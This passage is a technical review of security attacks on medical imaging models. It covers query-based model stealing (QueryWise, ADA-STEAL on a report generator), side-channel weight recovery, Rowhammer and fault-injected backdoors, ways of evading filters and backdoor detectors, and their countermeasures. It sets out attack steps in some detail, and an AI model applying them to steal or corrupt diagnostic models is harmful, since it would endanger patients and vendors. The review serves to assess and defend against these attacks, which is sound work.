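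Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the experiment with their own retinal model as the victim and 100,000 ImageNet pictures as queries. The victim model scored 71.1% and the copy 53.5%, a larger gap than in the original experiment. They also tested whether returning only hard labels protects the victim model, and the copy scored 59.3% with full probabilities and 54.7% with hard labels. But the copy that scored 53.5% in the first experiment also had full probabilities. The two experiments therefore differ by 5.8 points under that condition, more than the apparent 4.6-point effect of hiding the probabilities.

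Hard labels protected a classifier of 200 bird species much better than the retinal classifier, cutting the copied model's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0%. The likely reason is that a full answer contains 200 numbers for birds but only five for retinas. Many medical classifiers have few classes, so returning only a hard label, as SmartChest does, is probably a weak defence.

In these experiments, the victim model and the copy also both started from a network already trained on ImageNet. This helped the attacker, and real attackers would often have the same advantage because developers build many medical classifiers this way. When Atli and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier trained from scratch, their copy reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the victim model. When they attacked a fine-tuned classifier for the same task, the copy reached 94.8%, compared with 98.1%.

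### QueryWise: 5,000 hard labels

A medical vendor might notice 60,000 queries containing pictures of dogs and cars. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker tighter limits: 5,000 queries, hard labels only, and no access to the victim's training data. The attacker instead used proxy data, which were public medical images of the same type as the victim's.

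The main victim was RadFormer, a published network that classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. Its developers built it with a dataset of 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker's proxy data were 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos. The attacker ignored the videos' labels and queried RadFormer with 5,000 of the frames.

An ordinary thief would train on those 5,000 frames and discard the other 10,800. The team's method, QueryWise, uses them all and involves three networks. The anchor is an ordinary thief model, trained only on the queried frames and then frozen. The student is the network that becomes the final copy. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student's weights, updated after every training step:

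$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

The student's loss has one part for queried frames and one for the rest. With the team's settings, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{0.6\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{victim}} + 0.4\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{anchor}}}_{\text{queried frames}} + \underbrace{0.5\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{teacher}} + 0.5\,\mathrm{KD}_{\text{anchor}}}_{\text{other frames}}$$

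CE is the loss against the victim's hard label. KD measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the anchor or teacher, after both are made less extreme. An unqueried frame counts only if the anchor gives one class a probability above 95%, which excludes many of the anchor's uncertain predictions.

The unqueried frames contain no new information from the victim. If they help, it is because they show the student more of what ultrasound images look like, and because the anchor's probabilities restore some of the detail that hard labels leave out. The student changes with every batch and could reinforce its own latest mistakes. The teacher reduces this risk because it takes about 1,000 steps to replace 63% of its weights, so a single odd batch hardly affects it.

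| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% | – |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% | – |
| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% | – |
| ResNet-50 thief, spread-out queries | 71.31% | 71.43% | 87.50% | 68.85% |
| The same with QueryWise | 72.95% | 81% | 79% | 80.33% |
| DeiT thief, random queries | 71.31% | 78.57% | 81.25% | 74.59% |
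| The same with QueryWise | 77.05% | 90% | 76% | 77.05% |

DeiT is a newer type of image network than ResNet-50. For "spread-out queries", the attacker picked frames unlike those already sent, using a method called k-Center.

QueryWise improved the thief model's accuracy by between one and six percentage points in all five comparisons on gallbladder images, but not in the test on the second victim model, which detects COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia in lung ultrasound. That victim was 89.91% accurate, an ordinary thief 65.97%, and the QueryWise thief 63.87%. The QueryWise thief recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83% for the victim, so a hospital could not use it to detect COVID-19.

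The attacker may also have had unusually suitable proxy data for the gallbladder test. The victim's images and the public videos both came from earlier work by Basu and colleagues, so the videos may resemble those images more closely than data an outsider could find. The team does not report training a model on the videos' own labels, a comparison that would show how much of the thief model's performance came from the victim.

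### Did the copy outperform radiologists?

Raj and colleagues describe their best thief model's higher accuracy than the radiologists' as "a significant achievement". They don't state the size of the test set, but the models' percentages fit 122 images, 42 of them malignant. The thief's accuracy of 77.05% is 94 out of 122, the victim model's accuracy of 90.16% is 110 out of 122, and the victim's sensitivity of 92.86% is 39 out of 42. The radiologists' accuracies of 70.00% and 68.30% don't match any whole number of images out of 122, but they fit 84 and 82 out of 120, so the radiologists may have read a slightly different set.

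With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the thief model's accuracy runs from about 69% to 84%, and for radiologist A's from about 61% to 78%. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the interval for the 7-point difference runs from about −4 to +18 percentage points, so the thief model could plausibly be no better than the radiologist. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the full dataset has nearly six images per patient and images of the same patient tend to be similar. The 77.05% is also the highest score among 11 thief models tested on the same images, and choosing the highest score tends to overestimate a model's accuracy.

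The accuracy figure also measures more than cancer detection. The thief model's sensitivity and specificity imply that it correctly classified about 99 of 122 images (81%) as malignant or non-malignant. Its reported accuracy is lower, presumably because mistaking a normal gallbladder for benign disease, or the reverse, also counts as an error. The same calculation gives the radiologists about 82% and 78%, so the thief model falls between them at distinguishing malignant from non-malignant images.

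The thief model missed fewer cancers than the two radiologists, with a sensitivity of 90% against 71% and 73%, but it raised more false alarms. Some of this difference could come from a lower threshold for answering "malignant", which a radiologist could also adopt. "Comparable to two radiologists on a small set of still images" would be a fairer description than "outperforms radiologists". The result is still worrying for the vendor because the attacker needed only 5,000 answers.

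### Copied accuracy and copied mistakes

An attacker can aim to match the victim model's accuracy, its behaviour or its exact weights. Accuracy measures how often the copy gives the correct diagnosis, while agreement measures how often it gives the same answer as the victim. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a copy could predict the true labels better than the original while matching its answers poorly. Copying the exact weights guarantees perfect agreement, but networks with different weights can also give identical answers.

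The most accurate gallbladder copy matched the victim less closely than a less accurate one did. The most accurate thief, DeiT with QueryWise, got 94 of the 122 images right and also agreed with the victim on 94. The victim got 110 right, so the two had to agree on at least 82, and 94 is not especially high. The ResNet-50 thief with QueryWise got only 89 right but agreed with the victim on 98. At most 89 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so both models gave the same wrong answer on at least 9 images. The victim made only 12 mistakes, so this thief repeated at least three quarters of them.

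A company that wanted a good product would prefer the first copy, but an attacker who wanted to predict which scans would fool the original, perhaps to prepare an evasion attack, might prefer the second.

| Victim | Queries | Answers | Victim's accuracy | Thief's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, logistic model for diabetes | 9 | Probabilities | not given | not given | 100% |
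| Orekondy and colleagues, retina | 60,000 | Probabilities | 58.1% | 47.7% | not given |
| Atli and colleagues, retina | 100,000 | Probabilities | 71.1% | 53.5% | not given |
| Raj and colleagues, gallbladder | 5,000 | Hard labels | 90.2% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Raj and colleagues, lungs with QueryWise | 5,000 | Hard labels | 89.9% | 63.9% | 71.2% |

### ADA-STEAL: copying a radiology report generator

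Some newer models write a whole report on an X-ray instead of choosing a class. Each report contains far more information than a class label, but everyday photographs are less useful as queries because they tend to produce the same generic, normal report, and a copy trained on those reports learns little about disease.

Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, tried to solve this problem without any medical images. Their victim was CheXagent, a model with about 8 billion weights that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their attack, ADA-STEAL, repeats three steps:

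1. The attacker sends everyday pictures to the victim and trains the thief model on the reports that come back.
2. A free general-purpose language model, Zephyr-7B, writes more varied descriptions of chest X-rays, most of them abnormal. It works from a text prompt and sees no image.
3. The attacker adds noise to each picture so that the thief model becomes more likely to produce one of the new descriptions. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the victim, hoping that it responds in a similar way.

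To make the thief more likely to write the target report $\bar{Y}$ about a picture $X$, the noise should be

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X\,\mathcal{L}(M(X),\bar{Y})\big)$$

where $M$ is the thief model and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and the minus sign reverses the direction. Shen and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the target report less likely, but their stated aim requires it.

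The attacker trains the copy on what the victim model writes about the altered pictures, not on Zephyr's descriptions, so a medical error by Zephyr does limited harm. In one example, the victim model reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes when given an altered picture of a mushroom.

The team started with 500 pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs, and used 1,500 queries in total. They tested the copied models on two sets of chest X-rays, 3,858 from MIMIC-CXR and 590 from IU X-ray. The table shows RadGraph scores, which are higher when the findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, more closely match those in the radiologist's report. "Plain copying" means training on the victim model's reports on unaltered pictures.

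| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, CheXagent | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS with plain copying | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Modified CheXagent with plain copying | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent with ADA-STEAL | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The modified CheXagent almost matched the victim on IU X-ray, but it did not represent a realistic attack. The team had replaced only its language part with a general version and apparently kept the image part, which had already been trained on medical scans. An outsider attacking a secret model would not have such an image part. IDEFICS, a general model for images and text, better indicates what an outsider could achieve. It reached about three quarters of the victim's score on both datasets, and plain copying accounted for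 most of its improvement.

These scores compare the thief's reports with the radiologists', so they measure accuracy rather than agreement with the victim. They also don't show which diseases the thief would miss. Scores based on wording are even less informative. In a test with Med-Flamingo, a weaker victim, the thief scored 17.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, while the victim scored 12.8. IDEFICS had scored 14.6 before it learned anything from the victim. On RadGraph, the thief scored 1.2 and the victim 2.7.

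Shen and colleagues also tried the attack with real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR as the starting pictures. The RadGraph score on that collection fell from 14.1 with everyday pictures to 7.9, probably because the added noise spoiled the X-rays. Medical images could still be useful to a thief, who would have no reason to add noise to real X-rays and could simply collect the victim's reports on them.

### What a copy is worth

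A competitor who copies a cleared product does not get the product's clearance. The FDA clears a particular device on evidence from its manufacturer, so the competitor would still have to test the copy and submit its own results, as Milvue did for SmartChest. The competitor would also have to either explain or lie about where its training labels came from.

Copying the model mainly saves the cost of labelling. A radiologist who took a minute per image could label 5,000 images in about 83 hours, which a serious company could easily afford. But the victim model's answers might be better labels than a radiologist's. On the gallbladder test, the victim was 90% accurate and the radiologists about 70%, and more reading time wouldn't close that gap if radiologists can't see the answer in the images alone. A company could train the copy on the victim's answers first, then correct it with a smaller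 set of biopsy results.

A gallbladder copy that is 77% accurate makes 28 mistakes where the original makes 12, so it would be a poor substitute in a market where buyers compare test results. It might find customers where regulators do not check such software. A heavy user could also copy a product to avoid paying for each scan, a motive that Tramèr and colleagues list. They calculate that copying a logistic model on Google's service would have cost less than $0.10.

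An attacker may also use a copy to prepare other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack relied on a separately trained network, and a copied model could take that network's place. A copy can also help reconstruct training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and then recovered recognisable faces of all 40 people from the copy, whereas attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. The method could recover individual faces because the model had a separate class for each person. The classes in a diagnostic network are diseases, so the same method would at best produce a typical image of a disease and would be much less likely to expose a patient.

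### Distorted answers

Some defences slightly falsify the victim's probabilities to mislead a thief. Raj and colleagues tested three of them on a simpler version of the gallbladder model. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) and Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) distort the probabilities in ways that should push a thief's training in the wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) returns misleading answers mainly for images that look unlike the training data. The table shows accuracy under each defence. The "uncertain" thief submits the images for which its current copy's predictions are least certain.

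| Model | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Thief, random queries | 75.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Thief, uncertain queries | 74.6% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Thief, spread-out queries | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 79.5% |

No defence reduced the accuracy of all three thieves. The team does not explain why, but hard labels are probably part of the reason. Distorting the probabilities affects a thief who sees only the top class only if it changes that class, which also changes the answer the clinician gets. MAD lowered the victim's accuracy by 9 percentage points, or 11 of the 122 images, which no hospital should accept. AM lowered it by only one image and considerably reduced the accuracy of two of the three thieves, so it may deserve more testing. Its weakness is that public ultrasound frames can look much like the victim's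 own data.

Chance may explain some of the inconsistency. The table gives one figure per setting, again apparently from 122 images. The thief with spread-out queries got 11 more images right under GRAD² than without a defence, and the defence seems unlikely to have helped it that much. Repeated training runs would make it easier to tell which defences work.

Nobody has yet shown how to adapt these methods to written reports. Shen and colleagues did not test any defence against ADA-STEAL, and they argue that adding noise to the victim model's output suits classifiers better than text. Noise in a medical report could introduce false findings, which makes it an impractical defence for a vendor.

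### Query monitoring, rate limits and watermarks

Atli and colleagues built a filter that checks whether an image belongs to the victim model's task before the model returns an answer. For the retinal model, it caught 99% of everyday photographs and passed 99% of genuine retinal images. A vendor probably should not refuse every flagged image, since that would reject one genuine image in a hundred. It could instead investigate accounts with many flags. In 100 images, an ordinary clinic would have about one flag, while an attacker using everyday photographs would have about 99.

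Such a filter would probably have stopped the original retinal attack. It might also recognise ADA-STEAL's altered pictures, which still look nothing like X-rays to a person, but an attacker could try to design the noise to fool the filter as well. The filter would do little against the gallbladder attack, whose queries were real ultrasound images. Atli and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough data like the victim's would be practically undetectable.

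That conclusion may be too pessimistic for medical products. The filter checks each image separately, but a vendor can also review an account's whole history. The gallbladder attacker sent 5,000 frames from only 64 videos, so many would have been nearly identical, whereas a clinic sends a few images from each of many patients. An attacker could avoid this pattern by collecting images from more patients, but that makes the attack more expensive.

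Rate limits would mostly delay an attacker. At 100 queries a day, the 60,000 queries in the first retinal experiment would take about 20 months, but an attack using 5,000 would take only 50 days. A limit low enough to stop the smaller attack could also block legitimate queries from a busy hospital. No practical limit would protect a logistic risk score, which an attacker can copy with about ten queries. Atli and colleagues note that an attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. This is easier with a public website than with a product that a vendor installs under contract at a named hospital.

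Watermarks help an owner detect a copy after the theft. In DAWN, a watermarking scheme, the owner's model gives a few deliberately false answers, which the thief's model then learns. If the owner later finds a suspicious product and can query it, getting the same false answers suggests that it is a copy. These false answers make DAWN unsuitable for a diagnostic tool. If one answer in 1,000 were false, a hospital that sent 20,000 scans a year would receive 20 deliberately wrong results. Atli and colleagues raise a similar objection for software that detects malicious programs.

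Fingerprinting is safer because it uses the victim's existing behaviour and requires no false answers. The owner looks for unusual inputs on which copies tend to respond like the victim and independently trained models do not. The gallbladder copy repeated at least 9 of the victim's 12 mistakes, which suggests that ordinary errors could be part of the evidence. The owner would also have to test independent models, since some scans are difficult enough to mislead all of them. A fingerprint would not help against a thief who kept the copy private, for instance to prepare altered scans.

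## Hardware experiments: leaking and corrupting a model through the processor

Query limits and filters protect the interface through which a model receives images, but they do not stop attacks from a program running on the same processor or a probe held near the chip. Researchers have used both to steal or corrupt neural networks, though mostly small, non-medical ones. Gongye and colleagues tried two passive and two active attacks in 2020.

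### Watching the cache

A processor keeps recently used data and instructions in its cache, because loading them from main memory can take over 100 extra cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). A program can measure that delay. If two programs use the same software library, the computer may keep only one copy in memory, so the programs share its cache entries.

In the cache attack, a spy program clears one of the library's instructions from the cache and checks a moment later whether it is back in the cache. If it is, the neural network has used that instruction. An earlier attack, Cache Telepathy, checked by reloading the instruction and timing the load. Gongye and colleagues instead timed the clearing itself, which takes slightly longer if the instruction is in the cache. Their monitor is faster and can run continuously without synchronizing with the network.

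Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. The library splits large matrices into blocks and calls the same functions for each block, so the pattern of calls depends on the number and size of the layers. The team used this pattern to work out the network's structure, but not its weights. A vendor that built its product on a standard design such as ResNet-50 would lose little from this attack alone, but an attacker needs the structure to try to recover the weights.

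### Timing one multiplication

Computers store most decimal numbers in a format whose smallest ordinary value is about $1.175 \times 10^{-38}$. Nonzero numbers closer to zero are called subnormal, and many processors handle them with a slower routine. On an Intel desktop processor, Gongye and colleagues found that ordinary multiplication and multiplication by zero each took 10 cycles, while multiplication with a subnormal input or result generally took 124.

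Suppose a network multiplies an input $a$ by a secret weight $w$, and the attacker sets all the other inputs to zero. The multiplication is slow if the product is subnormal, that is, if

$$a\,|w| < m, \qquad m \approx 1.175 \times 10^{-38}$$

The attacker tries different values of $a$ until they find the threshold $a^{*}$ at which the time changes. The size of the weight is then $m/a^{*}$. For a weight of 0.25, the measurements would look like this:

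| Input $a$ | Product | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $8.0 \times 10^{-38}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-38}$, ordinary | 10 cycles |
| $4.8 \times 10^{-38}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, ordinary | 10 cycles |
| $4.6 \times 10^{-38}$ | $1.15 \times 10^{-38}$, subnormal | 124 cycles |
| $2.0 \times 10^{-38}$ | $0.5 \times 10^{-38}$, subnormal | 124 cycles |

The threshold lies between 4.6 and $4.8 \times 10^{-38}$, so the weight is between 0.245 and 0.256 in size. Further measurements narrow the range.

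A real layer multiplies each input by many weights, one for each unit. The total time then rises by 114 cycles for each product that becomes subnormal, which gives the attacker one threshold per weight but not the order of the weights. Additions can also be slow, and the team used the slow ones to find which weights belong to the same unit. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero, so they found the weights' signs by checking whether the network's output changed. They then moved on to the next layer.

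The team recovered a four-layer network in under an hour, and the copy was 96.04% accurate, the same as the original. The recovered first-layer weights were within about 0.2% of the true ones on average. With a coarser search, those weights were off by 16% on average, but the copy was still 91.93% accurate.

That network read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard practice dataset. The paper's abstract says that Gongye and colleagues "developed and tested" their attacks "over medical datasets", which fits the two active attacks but not this one. The mismatch probably arose because the paper accompanied an invited talk and reused a timing attack that members of the group had published separately the same year.

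The processor takes the same time whether a weight helps to recognise a digit or a tumour, so the choice of dataset matters less than the size of the network. The digit network had about 42,000 weights, while ResNet-18, a small network by medical standards, has 11.7 million. If the attack time grew in proportion to the number of weights, attacking ResNet-18 could take more than 11 days. The attack might also fail, because it relies on the processor doing the multiplications one after another, and processors usually do many at once when running large networks.

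A medical product would present two further obstacles. X-ray files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the smallest non-zero value in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 after scaling to between 0 and 1. The attacker would need a way to feed in raw decimal numbers instead. The attacker also needs to time a single layer to within 114 cycles, about 30 billionths of a second, whereas SmartChest takes 2 seconds to return an answer from a local server. Timing the answers from outside would probably be hopeless, so the attacker would need to run code on the machine or measure its chip directly.

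### Altered X-rays and a disturbed GPU

For the active attacks, Gongye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, using a public dataset of 6,354 images. One attack added noise too faint for a person to see, and they report that it effectively misled the network. This is an ordinary evasion attack, which requires no access to the processor.

The other attack disturbed the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most large networks. A circuit needs a moment to settle on each result. Lowering the voltage makes it settle more slowly, and raising the clock frequency gives it less time. If the chip stores the result before the circuit has settled, the value is wrong, and the program may continue without an error message. The set-up was realistic because the team disturbed a GPU while it was running the COVID-19 network. They report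 "a significant decrease" in the network's accuracy.

Hospital staff would probably notice a general fall in accuracy, especially if the network began to contradict obvious scans. Causing such a fall could sabotage a product, but it is much less useful for changing one patient's diagnosis. An attacker also normally needs administrator rights to change a GPU's voltage and frequency. Someone with those rights on a hospital server could simply replace the model, though a fingerprint check might catch them.

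### Rowhammer backdoors in medical models

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to change particular weights. Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025) proposed using Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory that holds those weights in *Hammering the Diagnosis*. They tested the idea mainly on vision transformers, a family of image networks that includes DeiT, but flipped the bits in software without hammering any memory chips.

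Their main target was MobileViT, which they had trained to classify skin lesions. They flipped four bits in each of five weights in the final layer, and accuracy fell from 91.73% to 86.83%. They then added a small white square to the test images and reported an attack success rate of about 82.5% for MobileViT and 92.56% for another network, Swin.

These rates are hard to accept as evidence of a backdoor. The team chose the weights for their position and likely influence, without training the network on the white square or calculating which bit flips would make it respond to the square, so nothing connects the flipped bits to the square. They also give no results for images with the square on an undamaged network, so the square may have had little effect.

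The measure of success also changes within the paper. On skin lesions, a high figure for images with the square counts as a successful attack, while on four other medical datasets a low figure does. For OrganSMNIST, a set of abdominal scans with 11 classes, accuracy was 81.41% before the attack and the figure with the square was 9.62%. If that figure is accuracy, the network may have put nearly every scan in the attacker's class, because about one in eleven would still be correct by chance. If it is the share of scans put in the attacker's class, as on skin lesions, an undamaged network would produce about the same figure.

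The damage from the flips alone was erratic. In a separate test on MobileViT, accuracy was 89.44% after 5 flips, 27.48% after 10, 85.31% after 20 and 51.65% after 50. Latibari and colleagues attribute the worst result to flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. In the main experiment, the four bits they flipped in each weight included the top bit of the exponent. Flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Five such weights should swamp the rest of the layer, so it is surprising that accuracy fell by only five percentage points. One possible explanation is that a single diagnosis dominated the test set.

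The simulation does support a narrower conclusion that a few flipped bits can ruin a medical network. The same number of flips cut DeiT's accuracy from 91.28% to 10.31%, a drop that a hospital would soon notice.

### From chosen bits to real memory chips

Unlike a simulation, which can flip any bit, a real attacker can flip only the bits that happen to be weak in a particular chip. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. Memory holds data in pages of 32,768 bits, so a page would have about 16 weak cells. If these were scattered at random, two chosen bits on the same page would both be weak on about one page in 4 million, and 16 gigabytes of memory holds roughly 4 million pages.

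The five weights in the MobileViT experiment lie within 3.7 kilobytes of each other, so they would occupy one page or two neighbouring ones. An attacker would need at least 12 exact flips on a single page, which is effectively impossible. Other researchers have made similar objections to earlier attacks. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* calls targeted attacks on compressed vision transformers infeasible with Rowhammer, partly because the flips were less than 4 kilobytes apart. Li, Meng and colleagues, in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, call flipping several bits at once "highly difficult in practice" and present a backdoor that needs only one flip.

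Roy and colleagues note that even one flip may not go as planned, because hammering also flips other weak bits nearby. These extra flips can spoil the backdoor or reduce the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and the weak bits differ even between chips of the same type. In their method, the attacker therefore first maps the chip's weak bits, then calculates how all the resulting flips would affect the network and arranges for the weights to sit where the flips most help the attack. On three ordinary memory chips, the attack success rate was close to 90% and accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 83%.

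The networks in that experiment classified everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a medical model. The experiment still makes a Rowhammer backdoor in a medical network more plausible than the medical study did, because its method works within the chip's limits and calculates which bits to flip using images that contain the trigger.

### Faults in small devices

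Wearable monitors and other small devices often run their networks on a microcontroller, a simple low-power chip. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) attacked such a chip with electromagnetic pulses and with brief drops in its supply voltage. They had planted a backdoor in the network that was triggered by a hardware fault instead of a mark on the image. A single well-timed fault changed one number inside the network, which then output the answer the attacker had chosen.

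The backdoor worked whenever the fault had the intended effect. Electromagnetic pulses had that effect in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the network and the operation, and voltage drops had it in 32.2% to 100%. In the hardest test on digits, where the success rate was 13%, the first success came within about six attempts half the time. But each fault alters only one answer, so an attacker who wanted a heart monitor to miss an arrhythmia for an hour would have to keep producing faults throughout.

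The attack could evade standard checks because the input image stays clean. Four backdoor detectors, including activation clustering, all found a conventional backdoor in the digit network. Only one found the backdoor when its trigger lay in the network's second layer, and none did in the equivalent CIFAR-10 network. The team made the attack easier by adding signals to the software that marked when each operation began. Finding the right moment would be harder on a product they could not modify, though they argue it is still possible.

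In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image networks. A single fault almost completely destroyed the accuracy of networks with decimal weights. Networks whose weights were 8-bit whole numbers lost less accuracy, and one kept an accuracy of around 70% on a task with 1,000 classes. This is probably because a fault in a decimal number's exponent can turn the number into "not a number", a special value that spreads through later calculations. An 8-bit weight can only become another whole number between −128 and 127.

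### Access to a server, a cloud service or a wearable

| Experiment | What the network classified | Run on hardware? | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gongye and colleagues, timing | Handwritten digits | Yes | Chosen decimal inputs and precise timings |
| Gongye and colleagues, altered images | Chest X-rays | No fault involved | The image before the network reads it |
| Gongye and colleagues, GPU faults | Chest X-rays | Yes | Control of the GPU's voltage and frequency |
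| Latibari and colleagues, Rowhammer | Skin lesions and other medical images | No, simulated | A program on the same machine and knowledge of the network |
| Roy and colleagues, Rowhammer | Everyday photographs | Yes | A program on the same machine, the exact weights and influence over where memory holds them |
| Hommes and colleagues, faults | Digits and everyday photographs | Yes | A backdoor planted in advance and physical access to the device |
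| Breier and colleagues, faults | Everyday photographs | Yes | Physical access to the memory chip |

The cache attack requires a program that shares a processor and a library with the network. This attack is not in the table because it reveals only the network's structure.

A hospital's own server normally runs only software that the hospital has installed, so an attacker would have to break in first. An intruder with enough control could copy the model file or alter scans directly, and would have little reason to exploit subnormal numbers. The exception is a model that its vendor keeps in a protected area of the processor, such as Intel's SGX, which even the server's administrator should not be able to read. Gongye and colleagues point out that side channels can still leak information from such areas.

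Cloud services suit the cache and Rowhammer attacks much better because programs from different customers may run on one machine. Roy and colleagues assume an attacker with an ordinary account on the victim's machine and no special privileges. They also assume the attacker knows the model's weights, citing public model repositories. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that uses a downloaded model unchanged, but a vendor's private model would be safer. A copy made from queries would not help, since its weights differ from the original's. The attacker would first have to steal the exact weights, perhaps through a side channel, and later get the trigger into a patient's scan.

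The Hacker News (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers extended Rowhammer to GPUs in July 2025 with an attack called GPUHammer. It also reports that a later attack, GPUBreach, could have serious implications for cloud services that share GPUs between customers.

A wearable rarely runs a stranger's programs, so there is little opportunity for cache attacks or Rowhammer, but anyone who buys, borrows or repairs one has physical access to the chip. A wearer who wanted a false reading could put the sensor on somebody else, which is far easier than injecting faults. A more plausible attacker is a competitor who buys one device and spends months measuring it to extract the model.

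### Countermeasures and their costs

The timing attack is the easiest to fix. Developers can set the processor to replace every subnormal result with zero, which removes the 114-cycle difference and can make the network faster. Gongye and colleagues warn that this can slightly reduce the precision of calculations and depends on the processor and compiler. It also leaves smaller timing differences. Removing those requires arithmetic that always takes the same time, which would probably slow the network down.

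Running the network on a machine that no outsider shares prevents the cache attack and Rowhammer, but requires extra hardware. Giving each program its own copy of the library is cheaper and stops this cache attack, but some other cache attacks do not need a shared library.

Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers makes the network smaller, rules out subnormal weights and limits the damage from random faults. In Latibari and colleagues' simulation, an 8-bit MobileViT lost 0.38 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 4.9 for the decimal version. The comparison is rough because an 8-bit number lacks most of the bits that they flipped in the decimal one. Using 8-bit weights does not stop a carefully designed backdoor. Roy and colleagues attacked both 8-bit and decimal networks, and Hommes and colleagues attacked only 8-bit ones.

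Memory makers have two defences against Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair isolated flips, and target row refresh recharges the neighbours of a row that a program accesses unusually often. Roy and colleagues cite a tool that gets around the refresh by varying the pattern of access, and Latibari and colleagues consider both defences insufficient against advanced attacks. A hospital or vendor could also check the weights while they are in use, since Rowhammer alters only the copy in working memory and fingerprinting the file on disk would not detect the change. Reloading the model would remove both the backdoor and the evidence of the attack.

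Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) defended against physical measurement in *No TPU Left Behind* by training several versions of each layer and having the device choose among them at random for every image. An attacker who measures the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions over many images then sees a mixture of different weights. The method works on a commercial Google chip for small devices without hardware changes, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Model size and running time grow roughly in proportion to the number of versions.

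The team judged the leakage with a statistic that compares measurements on one fixed input with measurements on random inputs:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f + \sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average signal, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $N$ the number of measurements, for fixed ($f$) and random ($r$) inputs. Mixing the versions raises the variance and so lowers $t$. In the best configuration, $t$ fell below the usual warning level of 4.5 for most of the network. But $t$ also grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so an attacker who takes four times as many roughly doubles it. A competitor who has bought the device and has no deadline may keep taking measurements.

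Protecting a small device against deliberate faults takes more computation. Hommes and colleagues had the chip perform an operation twice, disguised with a different random number each time, and compare the results. When they tested this on the step that copies the image into the network, none of 500 pulses got a false value past the check. Two precisely timed faults could still defeat it, although the researchers' equipment could not produce them quickly enough. The same protection for the network's multiplications would replace one instruction with ten and make the whole network run about ten times slower, which would be impractical for most battery-powered monitors.

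## Replay tests on medical devices and on recorded patient signals

A replay attack gives a neural network a genuine signal from the wrong time or the wrong patient, and it works even when the chip and the weights have no fault. Researchers have replayed commands to insulin pumps, played heart recordings into a wristband and spliced old data into intensive-care recordings. The pumps contained no neural network, but a network that calculates insulin doses would depend on the same kind of radio link.

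### Why a replayed signal looks normal

In the earlier example, an attacker recorded a heart monitor's signal and later sent it to the nurses' station as if it were live. Software that looks for impossible values would find nothing wrong, because only the time is false.

There is a mathematical limit on any detector that sees one short window of signal at a time. The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each window $x$ and flags the window if the score is above a threshold $t$. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal windows and $Q$ the distribution of replayed ones. If the two are the same, then for every threshold

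$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[s(x)>t] = \Pr_{x\sim P}[s(x)>t]$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 20% of replayed windows would also flag 20% of normal ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A bigger network or more training data would not help, because the equation holds for any score.

If the distributions differ a little, a detector can do a little better. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of windows. The detection rate can then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $d$, so

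$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}$$

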